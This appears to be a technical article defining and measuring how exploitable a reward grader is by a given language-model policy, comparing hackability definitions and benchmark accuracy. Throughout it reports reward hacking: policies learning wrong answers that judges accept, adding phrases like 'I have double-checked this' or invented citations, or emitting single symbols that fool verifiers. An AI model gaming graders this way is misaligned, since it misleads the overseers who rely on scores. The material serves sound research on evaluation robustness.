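# Defining and measuring how exploitable a grader is by a given policy

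## Background: policies, graders and the mistakes that training finds

Developers usually finish training a language model with reinforcement learning. The model, called the policy, writes answers, a grader scores them, and an algorithm makes the high-scoring answers more likely. Graders sometimes accept wrong answers, and the algorithm then makes those answers more likely too. Exploitability is the amount of such false acceptance that a training run, or any other search for high scores, could reach when starting from a given policy and using a given grader. People often describe this worry by saying that a model has become "stronger than its grader", but the phrase can mean several different things and doesn't provide a number.

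### Policies and graders

A policy assigns probabilities to actions. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) defines it as a mapping from everything an agent has seen and done so far to a distribution over its next action. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes a simpler version for language models, in which the prompt replaces the history and the whole completion counts as one action. A policy is then a probability distribution over outputs for each prompt. Two policies that usually give the same answer may still differ in how often they give a rare kind of wrong answer, which matters once training starts to make such answers more common.

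A grader takes a prompt and an output and returns a score. When a yes or no is needed, someone sets a threshold, and the grader accepts every output that scores above it. People use graders because most real tasks, unlike video games, have no built-in score. Leike and colleagues based their research programme on the assumption that, for many tasks, evaluating an outcome is easier than producing the right behaviour. They noted that this can fail for yes-or-no questions, where there is little to inspect besides the answer.

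Three kinds of grader are common. The first is a learned reward model, which is a language model with an extra output that returns a single number. People compare pairs of answers to the same prompt, and training adjusts the model to minimise −log σ(r₁ − r₂), where r₁ is the score of the preferred answer, r₂ is the score of the other, and σ is the sigmoid function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Only the difference between scores enters the formula, so a score of 3 means nothing by itself. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) therefore has to shift each reward model's scores so that the starting policy averages zero before comparing them across models.

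A prompted AI judge is a general-purpose language model with grading instructions. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, showed several open models a grade-school maths problem with a proposed solution and asked whether the final answer was correct. The score was how strongly the model favoured "Yes" over "No" as the next word. A judge with a reference answer mostly has to compare two answers, but these judges had none, so they had to either solve the problem or go by how plausible the solution looked. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026), a study of what policies inherit from their judges, cites a finding by Krumdick and colleagues that judges without a reference struggle on questions they cannot answer themselves.

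Human raters are the third kind of grader, and reward models usually imitate them. They are slow and expensive, and they make mistakes too. Lambert describes how preference data that gives too much weight to sounding supportive or confident can train a model to be sycophantic, which means telling users what they want to hear. Where a task allows it, developers can replace all three kinds with a verifier program, which runs tests or compares the final answer with a known one.

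Finding a grader's mistakes requires a trusted verdict from another source, called the gold label. Experimenters keep it out of training so that the policy cannot adapt to it. The gold label need not be perfect. Wang's came from a program that extracted the final number from each solution and compared it with the known answer. In a check of 300 solutions that a judge had accepted and the program had marked wrong, the program had misread 5.7%. Gao and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters, because enough human labels would have cost too much.

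### How training raises the score

In each training step, the policy generates answers to a batch of prompts, the grader scores them, and the algorithm adjusts the policy's weights to make high-scoring answers more probable and low-scoring ones less probable. The size and direction of each adjustment depend on the answer's advantage, a measure of how much better or worse than average it scored.

*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which computes that average from the scores of a group of answers to the same prompt. The policy writes 64 answers per question in the original work and 8 in Wang's experiments. Each answer's advantage is its score minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation.

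Suppose the grader gives 1 to two answers out of eight and 0 to the rest. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each accepted answer has an advantage of +1.73 and each rejected one −0.58. If one of the two accepted answers is wrong, training reinforces it as strongly as the right one. If the grader accepts all eight answers or none, every advantage is zero and the scores don't change the policy.

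A grader's false acceptances affect training only when the policy writes answers that the grader wrongly accepts. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026), a study of which flaws in AI judges turn up during training, states that the policy must sample the flawed pattern and the judge must reward it. A list of everything a judge would wrongly accept doesn't show which of those answers the policy will sample.

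A frozen grader is one that stays fixed throughout training. *DeepSeekMath* also describes an iterative version of GRPO that keeps training the reward model on the policy's newer outputs, with 10% of older data mixed in, because an old reward model may no longer be good enough to supervise the updated policy.

The usual measure of how far a policy has moved is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from its starting point:

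KL(π‖π₀) = Σ π(y) · log [π(y) / π₀(y)]

Here π is the trained policy, π₀ is the starting policy, and the sum runs over all outputs y to a prompt. The divergence measures how much more probable each output has become, on a logarithmic scale, averaged over outputs drawn from the trained policy. It is zero when the two policies are identical. For example, suppose a prompt has only two possible outputs, which the starting policy writes 90% and 10% of the time. If training reverses these shares, the divergence is 0.9 · ln 9 + 0.1 · ln(1/9), or about 1.76 nats, the unit used with natural logarithms.

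Many training recipes subtract β times this divergence from the reward to keep the policy close to where it started. Lambert shows that the best policy under this penalty gives each output a probability proportional to its starting probability times exp(score/β). An output that the starting policy never writes therefore stays at probability zero, however highly the grader would score it, and two outputs with equal scores keep the same ratio of probabilities. Real runs may not reach this optimum, and some, including Wang's, use no penalty.

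KL divergence is a poor measure for comparing the amount of optimisation across different methods. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning produced a far larger KL divergence than best-of-n sampling, which draws n outputs and keeps the one with the highest score. They also pointed out that a tiny, well-targeted change to a policy could alter its behaviour substantially with little increase in KL divergence.

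### Counting a grader's mistakes

Imagine 100 answers from one policy, each with a gold label and a verdict from the grader. Sorting them by both gives a confusion matrix:

| | Grader accepts | Grader rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right by the gold label | 48 | 12 | 60 |
| Wrong by the gold label | 10 | 30 | 40 |
| Total | 58 | 42 | 100 |

Most of the usual summary numbers come straight from these cells:

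| Measure | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| True-positive rate (sensitivity) | accepted right answers ÷ all right answers | 48/60 = 0.80 |
| Specificity | rejected wrong answers ÷ all wrong answers | 30/40 = 0.75 |
| False-positive rate (FPR) | accepted wrong answers ÷ all wrong answers | 10/40 = 0.25 |
| False-acceptance mass | accepted wrong answers ÷ all answers | 10/100 = 0.10 |
| Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) | (48·30 − 10·12) ÷ √(58·42·60·40) | 0.55 |

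The FPR and the false-acceptance mass are easy to confuse because they have the same numerator. But the FPR's denominator leaves out the right answers, so the FPR does not depend on how often the policy is right. If the same grader judges a weaker policy, with 20 right answers and 80 wrong ones, and its true-positive rate and FPR stay the same, it accepts 20 wrong answers out of the 100 total answers. The false-acceptance mass doubles to 0.20.

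MCC combines all four cells into one number, which is 1 for a perfect grader, around 0 for one that guesses and −1 for one that is always wrong. It is more informative than accuracy when most answers are right or most are wrong. If 95 out of 100 answers are right, a grader that accepts everything is 95% accurate, but its MCC is zero by convention. However, MCC still changes with the share of right answers. For the weaker policy it drops from 0.55 to 0.46, although the grader's two rates are the same.

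The area under the curve (AUC) is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect ranking. Computing it requires the grader's scores as well as its verdicts. The 100 answers above make 60 × 40 = 2,400 pairs of a right and a wrong answer. If the right answer has the higher score in 2,040 of them, the AUC is 0.85. From the matrix alone, we could only tell that the AUC is between 0.60 and 0.95, because the matrix doesn't show how the scores rank within the accepted answers or within the rejected ones. AUC does not depend on the threshold, which makes it useful for comparing graders, but a grader with a high AUC can still accept many wrong answers if its threshold is too low.

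Each of these numbers depends on both the grader and this batch of answers. A different policy would write different wrong answers, which may be easier or harder for the grader to catch.

### Reward hacking

Reward hacking means optimising a measurement at the expense of what it was meant to measure. Wang gives an example from a policy in training, which was asked to add up the pictures that three children had drawn. The policy correctly worked out, in clear sentences, that they had drawn 5, 8 and 28, but then wrote 5 + 8 + 28 = 31 instead of 41. The judge, a model with nearly five times as many parameters as the policy, gave the solution 0.82 on a scale from 0 to 1 and accepted it. An output like this, which the grader accepts but the gold label marks as wrong, is called an exploit. The policy need not have intended to deceive the judge. Its fluent solution with a wrong last line earned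 a reward, and GRPO made similar solutions more likely.

A single accepted mistake is weak evidence of hacking, since any grader has some false positives. The evidence for hacking is a gap between the grader's verdicts and the gold label that widens during training. In Wang's runs with a 1.5-billion-parameter policy and a 3-billion-parameter judge, the judge accepted 69% of answers to held-out problems at the start and 90% after 150 steps, while the share of answers that were correct went from 61% to 59%. The same recipe with the gold label as the reward raised that policy's accuracy by about 5 percentage points, so the policy could have learned something from the problems.

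Gao and colleagues had earlier seen a different result with learned reward models. Their gold score at first rose with the score the policy was optimising and later fell, a pattern they called overoptimization. Stopping such a run early keeps a real gain, but Wang's runs with AI judges showed no detectable gain.

A high score can also come from a leak in the test set-up. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), a study of agents that improve themselves in a loop, reports runs that scored 47 out of 47 on contract-analysis tasks, while the same skill scored 68.1% in a cleaned sandbox without tools. The trick was discovered because those runs had passed a test case that no honest agent can pass. Securing the sandbox closes this kind of leak. The wrong sum is harder to fix, because the judge had exactly the input it was supposed to have and still accepted the sum.

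### One grader, two policies

Wang trained two policies, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, against the same frozen judge, which had 3 billion. For each policy, he set the threshold so that the judge accepted 80% of that policy's correct answers before training. Before training, the judge accepted about 27% of the smaller policy's wrong answers and 36% of the larger one's. Between steps 101 and 150, it accepted 86% and 78%. So the judge looks safer with the smaller policy before training but with the larger one afterwards. This reversal may not be robust, since there were only four runs per policy and the later difference is modest, but the rise in accepted wrong answers is much too large to be noise.

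A claim that a grader is safe, or that it has an FPR of 27%, is therefore incomplete unless it specifies a policy and a stage of training. Researchers can measure the error rate on a fixed set of answers before training, but those answers may look nothing like what the policy will write later. They can measure the error rate directly on the trained policy's own outputs, but only after the run and only if someone can supply the gold labels. They can also try to predict what training will find from the starting policy's habits, from the relative skill of policy and grader, or from a deliberate search for exploits, but experiments are needed to test whether any of these predictions hold.

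## Exploitability as a property of a grader and a policy together

Before anyone can test a prediction of what training will find, they have to define what counts as finding it. Reinforcement learning theory offers two definitions of a hackable reward, and game theory offers a measure of how exploitable a player is. One small example is enough to compare them. Take the 100 answers from the confusion matrix in the background section, treat the counts as a policy's probabilities for a single prompt, and call this policy Start. Suppose that training could turn it into either of two others:

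| Policy | Right, accepted | Right, rejected | Wrong, accepted | Wrong, rejected | Proxy return | True return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 48% | 12% | 10% | 30% | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| Filtered | 74% | 3% | 16% | 7% | 0.90 | 0.77 |
| Hacked | 40% | 5% | 50% | 5% | 0.90 | 0.45 |

A return is a policy's average reward. The proxy return uses the grader's verdict, with 1 for an accepted answer and 0 for a rejected one, and the true return uses the gold label. Filtered is roughly Start with most of its rejected answers removed. Hacked produces accepted wrong answers five times as often as Start does. Filtered and Hacked have the same proxy return.

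### Rewards that rank policies in opposite order

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, compare two reward functions over a set of policies. Write J₁(π) and J₂(π) for the returns of a policy π under each. The two rewards are hackable relative to the set if it contains policies π and π′ with

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

and unhackable otherwise. Moving from Start to Hacked raises the proxy return from 0.58 to 0.90 and lowers the true return from 0.60 to 0.45, so the verdict and the gold label are hackable relative to any set that contains both policies. Relative to Start and Filtered alone they are unhackable, because both returns rise together. Filtered and Hacked alone don't make a hackable pair either, since their proxy returns are equal and the definition requires a strict disagreement. The grader is the same in all these cases, and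 only the set of policies has changed.

Skalse and colleagues proved that for any true reward on a finite set of policies, there is an unhackable reward that ranks the policies differently without giving them all the same return. Their proof gradually changes the true reward towards one that reverses the order of some policies, and stops where two policies tie. For example, the grader in the table could be changed to give 1 to the right answers it now accepts, 0.2 to the wrong answers it now accepts, and 0 to everything else. Start and Hacked would then both average 0.50, and Filtered would average 0.77. The changed grader does not distinguish Start from Hacked, but moving to a policy with a higher score never lowers the true return.

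The original theorem only required that at least two policies in the set have different visit counts. A policy's visit counts are the expected numbers of times it takes each action in each situation, with later steps counting less. For a single answer to a single prompt, they are the probabilities in the table. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026), a paper mainly about learned models of how an environment responds to actions, points out that this condition is too weak. Suppose the set contains only Start and Hacked. A reward function that ranks Start higher agrees with the gold label, one that ranks Hacked higher is hackable, and one that gives them the same return is trivial, so the reward function the theorem promises does not exist. The same thing happens whenever the visit counts of all the policies lie on one line, because a reward function can then only rank the policies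 in one order, rank them in the reverse order, or tie them all. The corrected theorem therefore requires visit counts that are not all on one line. The paper calls the oversight minor, and the new condition is easy to meet.

It is hard to guess which imperfect rewards are safe. Skalse and colleagues describe a robot that chooses which of three rooms to clean, where each clean room is worth 1 to the robot's owner. A reward that counts only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, but one that counts only the attic is hackable because it gives a higher return for cleaning the attic than for cleaning both of the other rooms.

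These safe cases disappear if the policy can adjust its probabilities freely. The relevant theorem covers sets of policies that contain an open set, roughly a policy together with every small change to its probabilities. On such a set, two non-trivial rewards are unhackable only if they rank all the policies identically. The safe grader from the finite example illustrates why. If Hacked replaces one more rejected wrong answer in every hundred with an accepted wrong one, its average score rises from 0.50 to 0.502, above Start's, while its true return stays at 0.45.

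*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* gives a geometric reason. At any policy, each of the two returns has a direction in which it rises fastest. If these directions differ, some small change to the policy raises one return and lowers the other. If they coincide everywhere, the two returns rank all policies the same way. Leaving out bad policies doesn't prevent exploitation, because the theorem also covers the set of all policies whose return is within some fixed distance of the best possible, however small.

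Almost every real grader is hackable by this standard, so the label does little to separate good graders from bad ones. This conclusion may not apply to language models, because a language model has far fewer weights than possible outputs, so the policies it can represent do not contain an open set. But Skalse and colleagues show that hackability is avoidable on some infinite policy sets without an open subset and unavoidable on others, so the lack of an open set does not determine which case applies to a language model.

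The larger problem is that the definition ignores how likely training is to reach the bad policy. A dishwashing reward would count as hackable because it gives little credit to a robot that solves climate change, even though training a robot to wash dishes will not produce that policy. Skalse and colleagues call their definition "arguably too strict" and note that a hackable reward may never lead to hacking. They suggest that future work measure hackability in proportion to the probability of encountering the relevant policies.

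*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* proposes a graded version for its own setting, in which a disagreement counts only if the two policies differ by more than some ε in both returns. In the table, Start and Hacked differ by 0.32 in proxy return and 0.15 in true return, so their disagreement counts for every ε below 0.15. The threshold removes negligible disagreements but still doesn't show whether training would get from Start to Hacked.

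### A proxy that holds only for the starting policy

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, make the starting policy part of their definition of reward hacking. They argue that a definition should distinguish reasonable proxies from absurd ones. For example, optimising the negative of the true reward lowers the true reward, but this shouldn't count as reward hacking because the negative was never a reasonable proxy.

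They therefore first define a proxy as a reward whose correlation r with the true reward is positive over the situations and actions that a base policy visits. For a model that gives one answer per prompt, r is the correlation over the base policy's own answers. When both the verdict and the gold label are yes or no, r is the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 0.55 for Start. Reward hacking then occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy has a lower true return than the base policy. With Start as the base, Hacked is a case of reward hacking and Filtered is not. A proxy is hackable if some policy with the highest possible proxy return has a lower true return than the base policy. The grader in the table is hackable because a policy that wrote only wrong answers that the grader accepts would have a proxy return of 1 and a true return of 0.

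Laidlaw and colleagues tested the definition in four realistic environments and a toy one. In a traffic simulator, a policy controlled some of the cars and earned reward for average speed, while the true reward depended on total commuting time. The two rewards correlated under ordinary driving, but the trained policy blocked the on-ramps, which kept highway traffic fast and left the other cars waiting indefinitely. The true return fell from about −2,300 to −57,400. In all five environments, the correlation was positive for the base policy, and unrestricted training pushed the true return below the base policy's.

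The definition leads to a guarantee. Let π₀ be the base policy, R the true reward, R̃ the proxy, and σ the standard deviation of each reward under π₀. Their Theorem 5.1 states that

[J(π, R) − J(π₀, R)] / σ_R ≥ (1/r) · { [J(π, R̃) − J(π₀, R̃)] / σ_R̃ − √[(1 − r²) · χ²(π‖π₀)] }

The left side is the true improvement over the base policy, in standard deviations. On the right is the proxy improvement minus a penalty for moving away from the base. For single answers, the chi-squared divergence is

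χ²(π‖π₀) = Σ [π(y) − π₀(y)]² / π₀(y)

so it grows quickly when a rare output becomes common. In tasks with several steps, the sum runs over the situations and actions that the policies visit.

The proof first rescales both rewards to have mean 0 and variance 1 under the base policy. Subtracting r times the true reward from the proxy leaves a remainder that the true reward cannot account for, with mean 0 and variance 1 − r² under the base policy. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, switching to the policy π can raise the remainder's mean by at most √[(1 − r²) · χ²]. Any proxy improvement beyond that must come from the true reward.

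Filtered and Hacked have the same proxy improvement, 0.32, or 0.65 standard deviations. But χ² is 0.42 for Filtered and 1.86 for Hacked. Most of Hacked's χ² comes from accepted wrong answers, whose rise from 10% to 50% contributes 0.4²/0.1 = 1.6. The theorem guarantees a true return of at least 0.69 for Filtered, which is better than Start, but only 0.16 for Hacked. The actual returns are 0.77 and 0.45, so both guarantees hold.

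*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) derives a variant by finding the worst true reward consistent with a given correlation, mean and variance under the base policy. This formula raises the guarantees to 0.77 and 0.28. Both grader scores are 0.90, but the shift in the trained policy's probabilities can still give some warning, even without gold labels for that policy.

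However, applying the theorem requires knowing r, which takes gold labels on the base policy's outputs. The trained policy must also never produce an output to which the base policy gives zero probability because, as Liu and colleagues note, the correlation places no limit on how bad the true reward can be for such outputs. Language models usually give every string some tiny probability, so they meet this condition formally, but the penalty can become enormous. If an output's probability grows from one in a million to 10%, it adds about 10,000 to χ², and the guarantee becomes useless. A positive guarantee is also not always available. For every r between 0 and 1, Laidlaw and colleagues construct a problem in which some policy improves both rewards but the right side of the inequality is not above zero for any policy.

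Comparing true returns also misses exploits that leave the true return unchanged. Suppose all of Start's rejected wrong answers became accepted wrong answers. Its proxy return would rise from 0.58 to 0.88 while its true return stayed at 0.60, so this definition would count no reward hacking, even though 40% of the answers would now be exploits. Wang's larger policy came close to this. After training, the judge accepted far more of its answers, but the share of correct answers barely changed. This is a serious failure for someone who relies on the grader to filter out wrong answers.

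### What a best response gains

*ApproxED* (2023), a paper on finding equilibria, describes exploitability in game theory as a measure of how much players can gain by changing their own strategy while the others keep theirs. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who always plays rock loses every game to an opponent who switches to paper. A player who picks each option a third of the time has zero exploitability, because no opponent can beat that strategy on average.

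*Approximate Exploitability* (Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues, 2020) defines exploitability for two-player zero-sum games. One player keeps a fixed strategy, and the opponent plays a best response, which is the strategy that lowers the first player's result the most. The first player's loss is the result it could have guaranteed with optimal play minus the result it gets against the best response. Exploitability is the average of this loss over the two players.

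Fixing one player turns the game into an ordinary reinforcement learning problem for the other, as when a policy trains against a frozen grader. However, grading is only partly adversarial. A best response to the grader in the table has a proxy return of 1, which is 0.42 more than Start, but its answers could all be right. To measure exploits, the payoff must be 1 only when the grader accepts a wrong answer. The best response then gives only wrong answers that the grader accepts, and earns 1.

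A grader with a single flaw would get this worst possible result, and so would a grader that accepts everything. Timbers and colleagues describe the same problem in chess, where a strong player that loses to one clever line of play is as exploitable as one that always resigns. They propose measuring how hard the exploit is to learn, for example by how much training it takes. They therefore trained an opponent with reinforcement learning and search to approximate the best response. Its winnings are a lower bound on exploitability, because a better opponent might win more.

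How close the bound comes to the true value depends on the search, so a low bound may only mean that the search was poorly suited to the policy. In a simplified form of two-player poker, the learned opponent found 99% of the possible winnings against a player that acts at random, while an older method built around a poker-specific rule found 65%. Against a player that always calls, the learned opponent found only 69%, while the older method found 99% because its rule assumes an opponent who always calls.

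Ordinary opponents reveal even less about how exploitable a player is. In Leduc poker, a small version of the game, a nearly optimal strategy that was built to be safe against everyone, and did not adapt to its opponent's weaknesses, won only about 30% of what a best response could have won from a weak player. Similarly, the outputs of a policy that has never trained against a grader can greatly understate how much the policy could exploit it after training.

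Timbers and colleagues also trained their opponent against their own version of AlphaZero, a program that learns board games by playing itself. The opponent learned to beat AlphaZero reliably at Go, but this took significantly longer when AlphaZero had more time to search. The exploit worked because AlphaZero evaluated final positions incorrectly under the computer's scoring rules. Human players would have counted the same games as wins for AlphaZero. So just calling AlphaZero "exploitable" would leave out how much effort the attack took and that it depended on how the games were scored.

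### A working definition

The following working definition does not appear in this form in any of these works. It combines the starting policy from Laidlaw and colleagues with the search from Timbers and colleagues, and it counts accepted wrong answers instead of lost reward.

In symbols, the false-acceptance mass of a policy π under a grader G is

M(π) = Σ π(y) · P(G accepts y) · [y is wrong]

averaged over prompts. The square bracket is 1 if the gold label marks y as wrong and 0 otherwise. The acceptance probability is 0 or 1 for a grader that always gives the same verdict on the same output. Now fix a starting policy π₀, a search procedure and a budget. The exploitability of G by π₀ under that search and budget is the highest M(π) among π₀ itself and all the policies that the search produces within the budget, averaged over repeated runs.

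The search may simply look for high scores, as ordinary training does, or look for accepted wrong answers directly, as an attacker trained with gold labels does. The budget can be a number of samples, a number of training steps or a limit on divergence from π₀. The definition produces three levels of error, here with the numbers from the table:

| Level | What the search may do | False-acceptance mass |
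|---|---|---|
| Error at the start | Nothing | 0.10 |
| Error within a budget | Draw many answers from Start and keep an accepted one | 0.17 |
| Error within a budget | Train until Start has become Hacked | 0.50 |
| Worst case over all outputs | Write anything | 1.00 |

The error within a budget is at least the error at the start, because π₀ is one of the candidates, and at most the worst case. Increasing the budget for the same search can't lower it. The worst case is the share of prompts that have at least one wrong output the grader is certain to accept. This share is probably close to 1 for most graders of free text, which makes it a poor basis for comparing them. The two middle rows differ because training can make one kind of accepted answer more common than another, whereas drawing more answers from Start leaves the ratio of right to wrong accepted answers at 48 to 10.

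Exploitability differs from inaccuracy, which counts every mistake on a fixed set of outputs, including the rejection of right answers. A few mistakes can do great damage. In *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025) point out that a hand-written reward can lead to a very bad policy even though correcting it on a few transitions (steps from one situation to the next) may be enough to restore the best one. A grader can also make many mistakes that do no harm. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026), a theoretical study of policy gradient methods (the family that includes GRPO), proves that some reward errors hardly affect training and that others speed it up. For example, scoring mediocre outputs lower than they deserve can help, because policies otherwise tend to get stuck on them for a long time.

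Exploitation is the false acceptance that a particular policy actually produces. By the end of training, the judge's acceptance rate for Wang's larger policy was 31 percentage points above the share of correct answers, so at least 31% of the answers were wrong but accepted. This exploitation gives a lower bound on exploitability for that judge, starting policy and training recipe. A run with little exploitation is much weaker evidence that exploitability is low, because training may have stopped too early or the policy may have happened not to find a flaw in the judge.

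### Two hard cases

Suppose a judge accepts any answer that contains a particular string of 40 random characters. This flaw is fatal in the worst case, because adding the string makes any wrong answer acceptable. But if the starting policy writes the string only once in a trillion answers, a training run that samples a million answers has about a one-in-a-million chance of ever producing it, and training can't reinforce a string that is never sampled. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* supports this with a proof that errors on outputs that are improbable under the initial policy have a negligible effect on policy gradient training. Within this budget, the judge is therefore practically no more exploitable by this policy than it would be without the flaw.

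Both reward-hacking definitions count this judge as hackable, but neither distinguishes it from a judge whose flaw the policy often triggers by accident. The usual estimate of that difference is exposure, which is how often the policy writes a kind of output multiplied by how often the grader wrongly accepts it. The low exposure here applies only to the stated search and starting policy. Someone who can read the judge's instructions might find the string in a minute, and a policy whose training data included the string might write it much more often. The policy can also become more likely to trigger a flaw during training, since reinforcing one behavior in a neural network changes the probability of others.

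The chess experiments of Timbers and colleagues show how such a search can fail. Their learned opponent could exploit the version of the program trained for 50,000 steps, but not those trained for 100,000 or more. They believe the opponent never won by chance against the later versions and so had no signal to learn from. Those versions may still have had exploitable weaknesses that the search missed.

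A judge that reaches the right verdict but reverses it 20% of the time, with a new random draw for every grading, is quite inaccurate. For Start, which is wrong 40% of the time, the FPR is 0.20 and the false-acceptance mass is 0.08. But every right answer has an expected score of 0.8 and every wrong answer 0.2, whatever its wording. The proxy return is therefore 0.2 plus 0.6 times the true return, so the two rank all policies identically and are unhackable even on the set of all policies. The only way to raise the expected score is to be right more often, which lowers the false-acceptance mass. The noise weakens the training signal, but the exploitability under a search for high scores stays at the starting value of 0.08.

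Another judge accepts 80% of right answers and, among wrong ones, exactly those that end with "I have double-checked this". If a fifth of Start's wrong answers end that way, this judge has the same FPR and false-acceptance mass as the noisy one. But the policy can learn to write that sentence, and if it does so in all its wrong answers, the false-acceptance mass rises from 0.08 to 0.40. Because the two judges have identical error rates on Start's outputs, telling them apart requires a search or an examination of which wrong answers each one accepts.

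Random errors can still mislead someone who selects outputs by their scores. If a user draws many answers from Start and keeps one that the noisy judge accepted, the kept answer is wrong 14% of the time. If the judge graded those wrong answers again, it would accept only a fifth of them, because it accepted them by chance the first time. M(π) therefore uses the probability of acceptance, not the verdict that led to the selection.

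Few AI judges are noisy in this harmless way. A judge that always gives the same text the same score has fixed errors, even if they look random to a person reading them. If training repeats a prompt many times, a wrong answer that the judge accepts is rewarded each time, and the policy can memorise it. Memorised answers raise the false-acceptance mass on the training prompts but not on new ones, so researchers measuring exploitability also have to specify which prompts they used.

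## Accuracy on a fixed test set

Researchers rarely measure exploitability directly. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) notes that when nobody knows the true reward, the usual way to evaluate a reward model is to train a policy on it and examine the outputs. This takes a lot of compute, and the result may depend on how much is used, on the algorithm and on other choices. In *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training* (2026), the reinforcement learning runs took about 2,950 GPU-hours, while scoring, sampling and training the reward models took under 100. So most comparisons of graders instead measure accuracy on a fixed set of outputs that other models wrote earlier, which takes less compute.

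### How the test sets are made

In most benchmarks for reward models, each item has a prompt, a better answer and a worse answer. The reward model gets a point if it scores the better answer higher, so guessing earns 50%. *RewardBench* (2024), an early and widely used example, contains pairs of answers that differ in subtle but verifiable ways, such as a bug in a program or a wrong fact.

Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, object that the worse answers in such benchmarks are often artificial, made by altering a good answer or changing the prompt to force an error. In training, a reward model has to judge the policy's natural mistakes. Their benchmark, Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), uses 16,038 pairs from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between the answers of two anonymous models. It also includes 2,555 prompts, each with 32 answers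 from a single model, and a program checks whether each answer is right.

Test sets for verifiers usually contain individual answers, each with a label. In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) collected 8,000 answers that four models gave to maths problems. GPT-4o labelled each answer by comparing it with a reference answer. Its labels agreed closely with those of two human annotators; Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement corrected for chance, was 0.93.

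A grader's accuracy depends heavily on which outputs are in the test set. *Think Twice* (2025) reports that the reward model Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B is 93.8% accurate on *RewardBench* but 60.2% accurate on the RMB benchmark. InternLM2-7B-Reward scores 87.6% and 67.1%, so the two benchmarks rank the models in opposite order.

Training makes this problem worse because it changes the outputs that the grader has to judge. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that during training the reward model scores only the current policy's answers to the training prompts. The benchmark's answers stay the same, so a frozen grader's accuracy on them never changes.

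### Why 98% can be worse than 93%

Suppose a test set contains 1,000 answers from a mix of models, half of them right and half wrong. Grader A makes 20 mistakes, because it accepts any answer that ends with an invented textbook citation, and 20 of the wrong answers do. Grader B makes 70 mistakes, rejecting 20 right answers and accepting 50 wrong ones that have nothing in common.

Suppose a policy always solves half of its prompts and never solves the other half. On the prompts it can't solve, 4% of its answers end with an invented citation. If GRPO samples eight answers per prompt, about 28% of the groups on these prompts (1 − 0.96⁸) contain at least one such answer. Grader A accepts the answers with invented citations and rejects the rest, so GRPO reinforces the citations until the policy adds one whenever it can't find the right answer. Grader B also accepts some wrong answers, but they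 share no feature that the policy could reuse on a new prompt.

| | Grader A | Grader B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the test set | 98% | 93% |
| False-acceptance mass before training | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| False-acceptance mass after training | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| Accuracy on the trained policy's answers | 50% | 93% |

Grader A is more accurate on the test set and even on the starting policy's answers, but it is ten times as exploitable. This result depends on the policy. If the policy never invented citations, Grader A would accept none of its wrong answers and would be the safer choice.

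### A more accurate verifier that failed in training

Huang and colleagues found a real case of this kind. They started with rule-based verifier programs. More than 99% of the answers these programs accepted were right, but they also rejected many right answers written in an unexpected format, such as 45° where the reference was π/4. On the hardest of four maths datasets, one program rejected 22% of the right answers.

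To recover these answers, the researchers had a small language model recheck whatever the program rejected. They compared DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B with a version fine-tuned on about 20,000 of its own responses, keeping only those whose verdict matched GPT-4o's. On a static test set of answers that the program had not accepted, fine-tuning raised precision (the share of accepted answers that are right) from 0.68 to 0.73 and recall (the true-positive rate) from 0.49 to 0.62.

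They then used GRPO to train the same 7-billion-parameter policy with each verifier. With the original verifier, the policy averaged 57.3% on six maths benchmarks, compared with 55.0% for the program alone, and its reward stayed close to GPT-4o's verdicts. With the fine-tuned verifier, the reward rose sharply after about 450 steps, but the share of answers that GPT-4o marked correct eventually fell steeply. The policy had learned to answer with a single symbol, such as "{", or with long gibberish. The best checkpoint from this run averaged 55.6%. In a similar experiment on general science questions, training with the fine-tuned verifier lowered the policy's score on a difficult science benchmark from 36.4% to 35.9%.

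The static test probably missed this flaw because ordinary models rarely answer a maths problem with a single bracket. Huang and colleagues later tested the verifiers on 13 kinds of junk answer. The fine-tuned verifier accepted 29.5% of the answers consisting only of empty symbols, and the original accepted 23.6%. So the original verifier had much the same flaw, but the policy didn't exploit it in that run. The researchers suspect their policy was not strong enough to find it.

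Higher accuracy does not necessarily make a verifier more exploitable. Two other verifiers, general-verifier and xVerify-3B-Ia, had a precision of 0.90, with recall of 0.86 and 0.78 respectively. These scores were far better than those of either version of the small model, yet neither verifier showed signs of exploitation in training. xVerify gives its verdict without writing out reasoning and accepted almost none of the junk answers. But general-verifier accepted 22.1% of the answers with a misleading opening phrase, so a policy might still have been able to exploit it.

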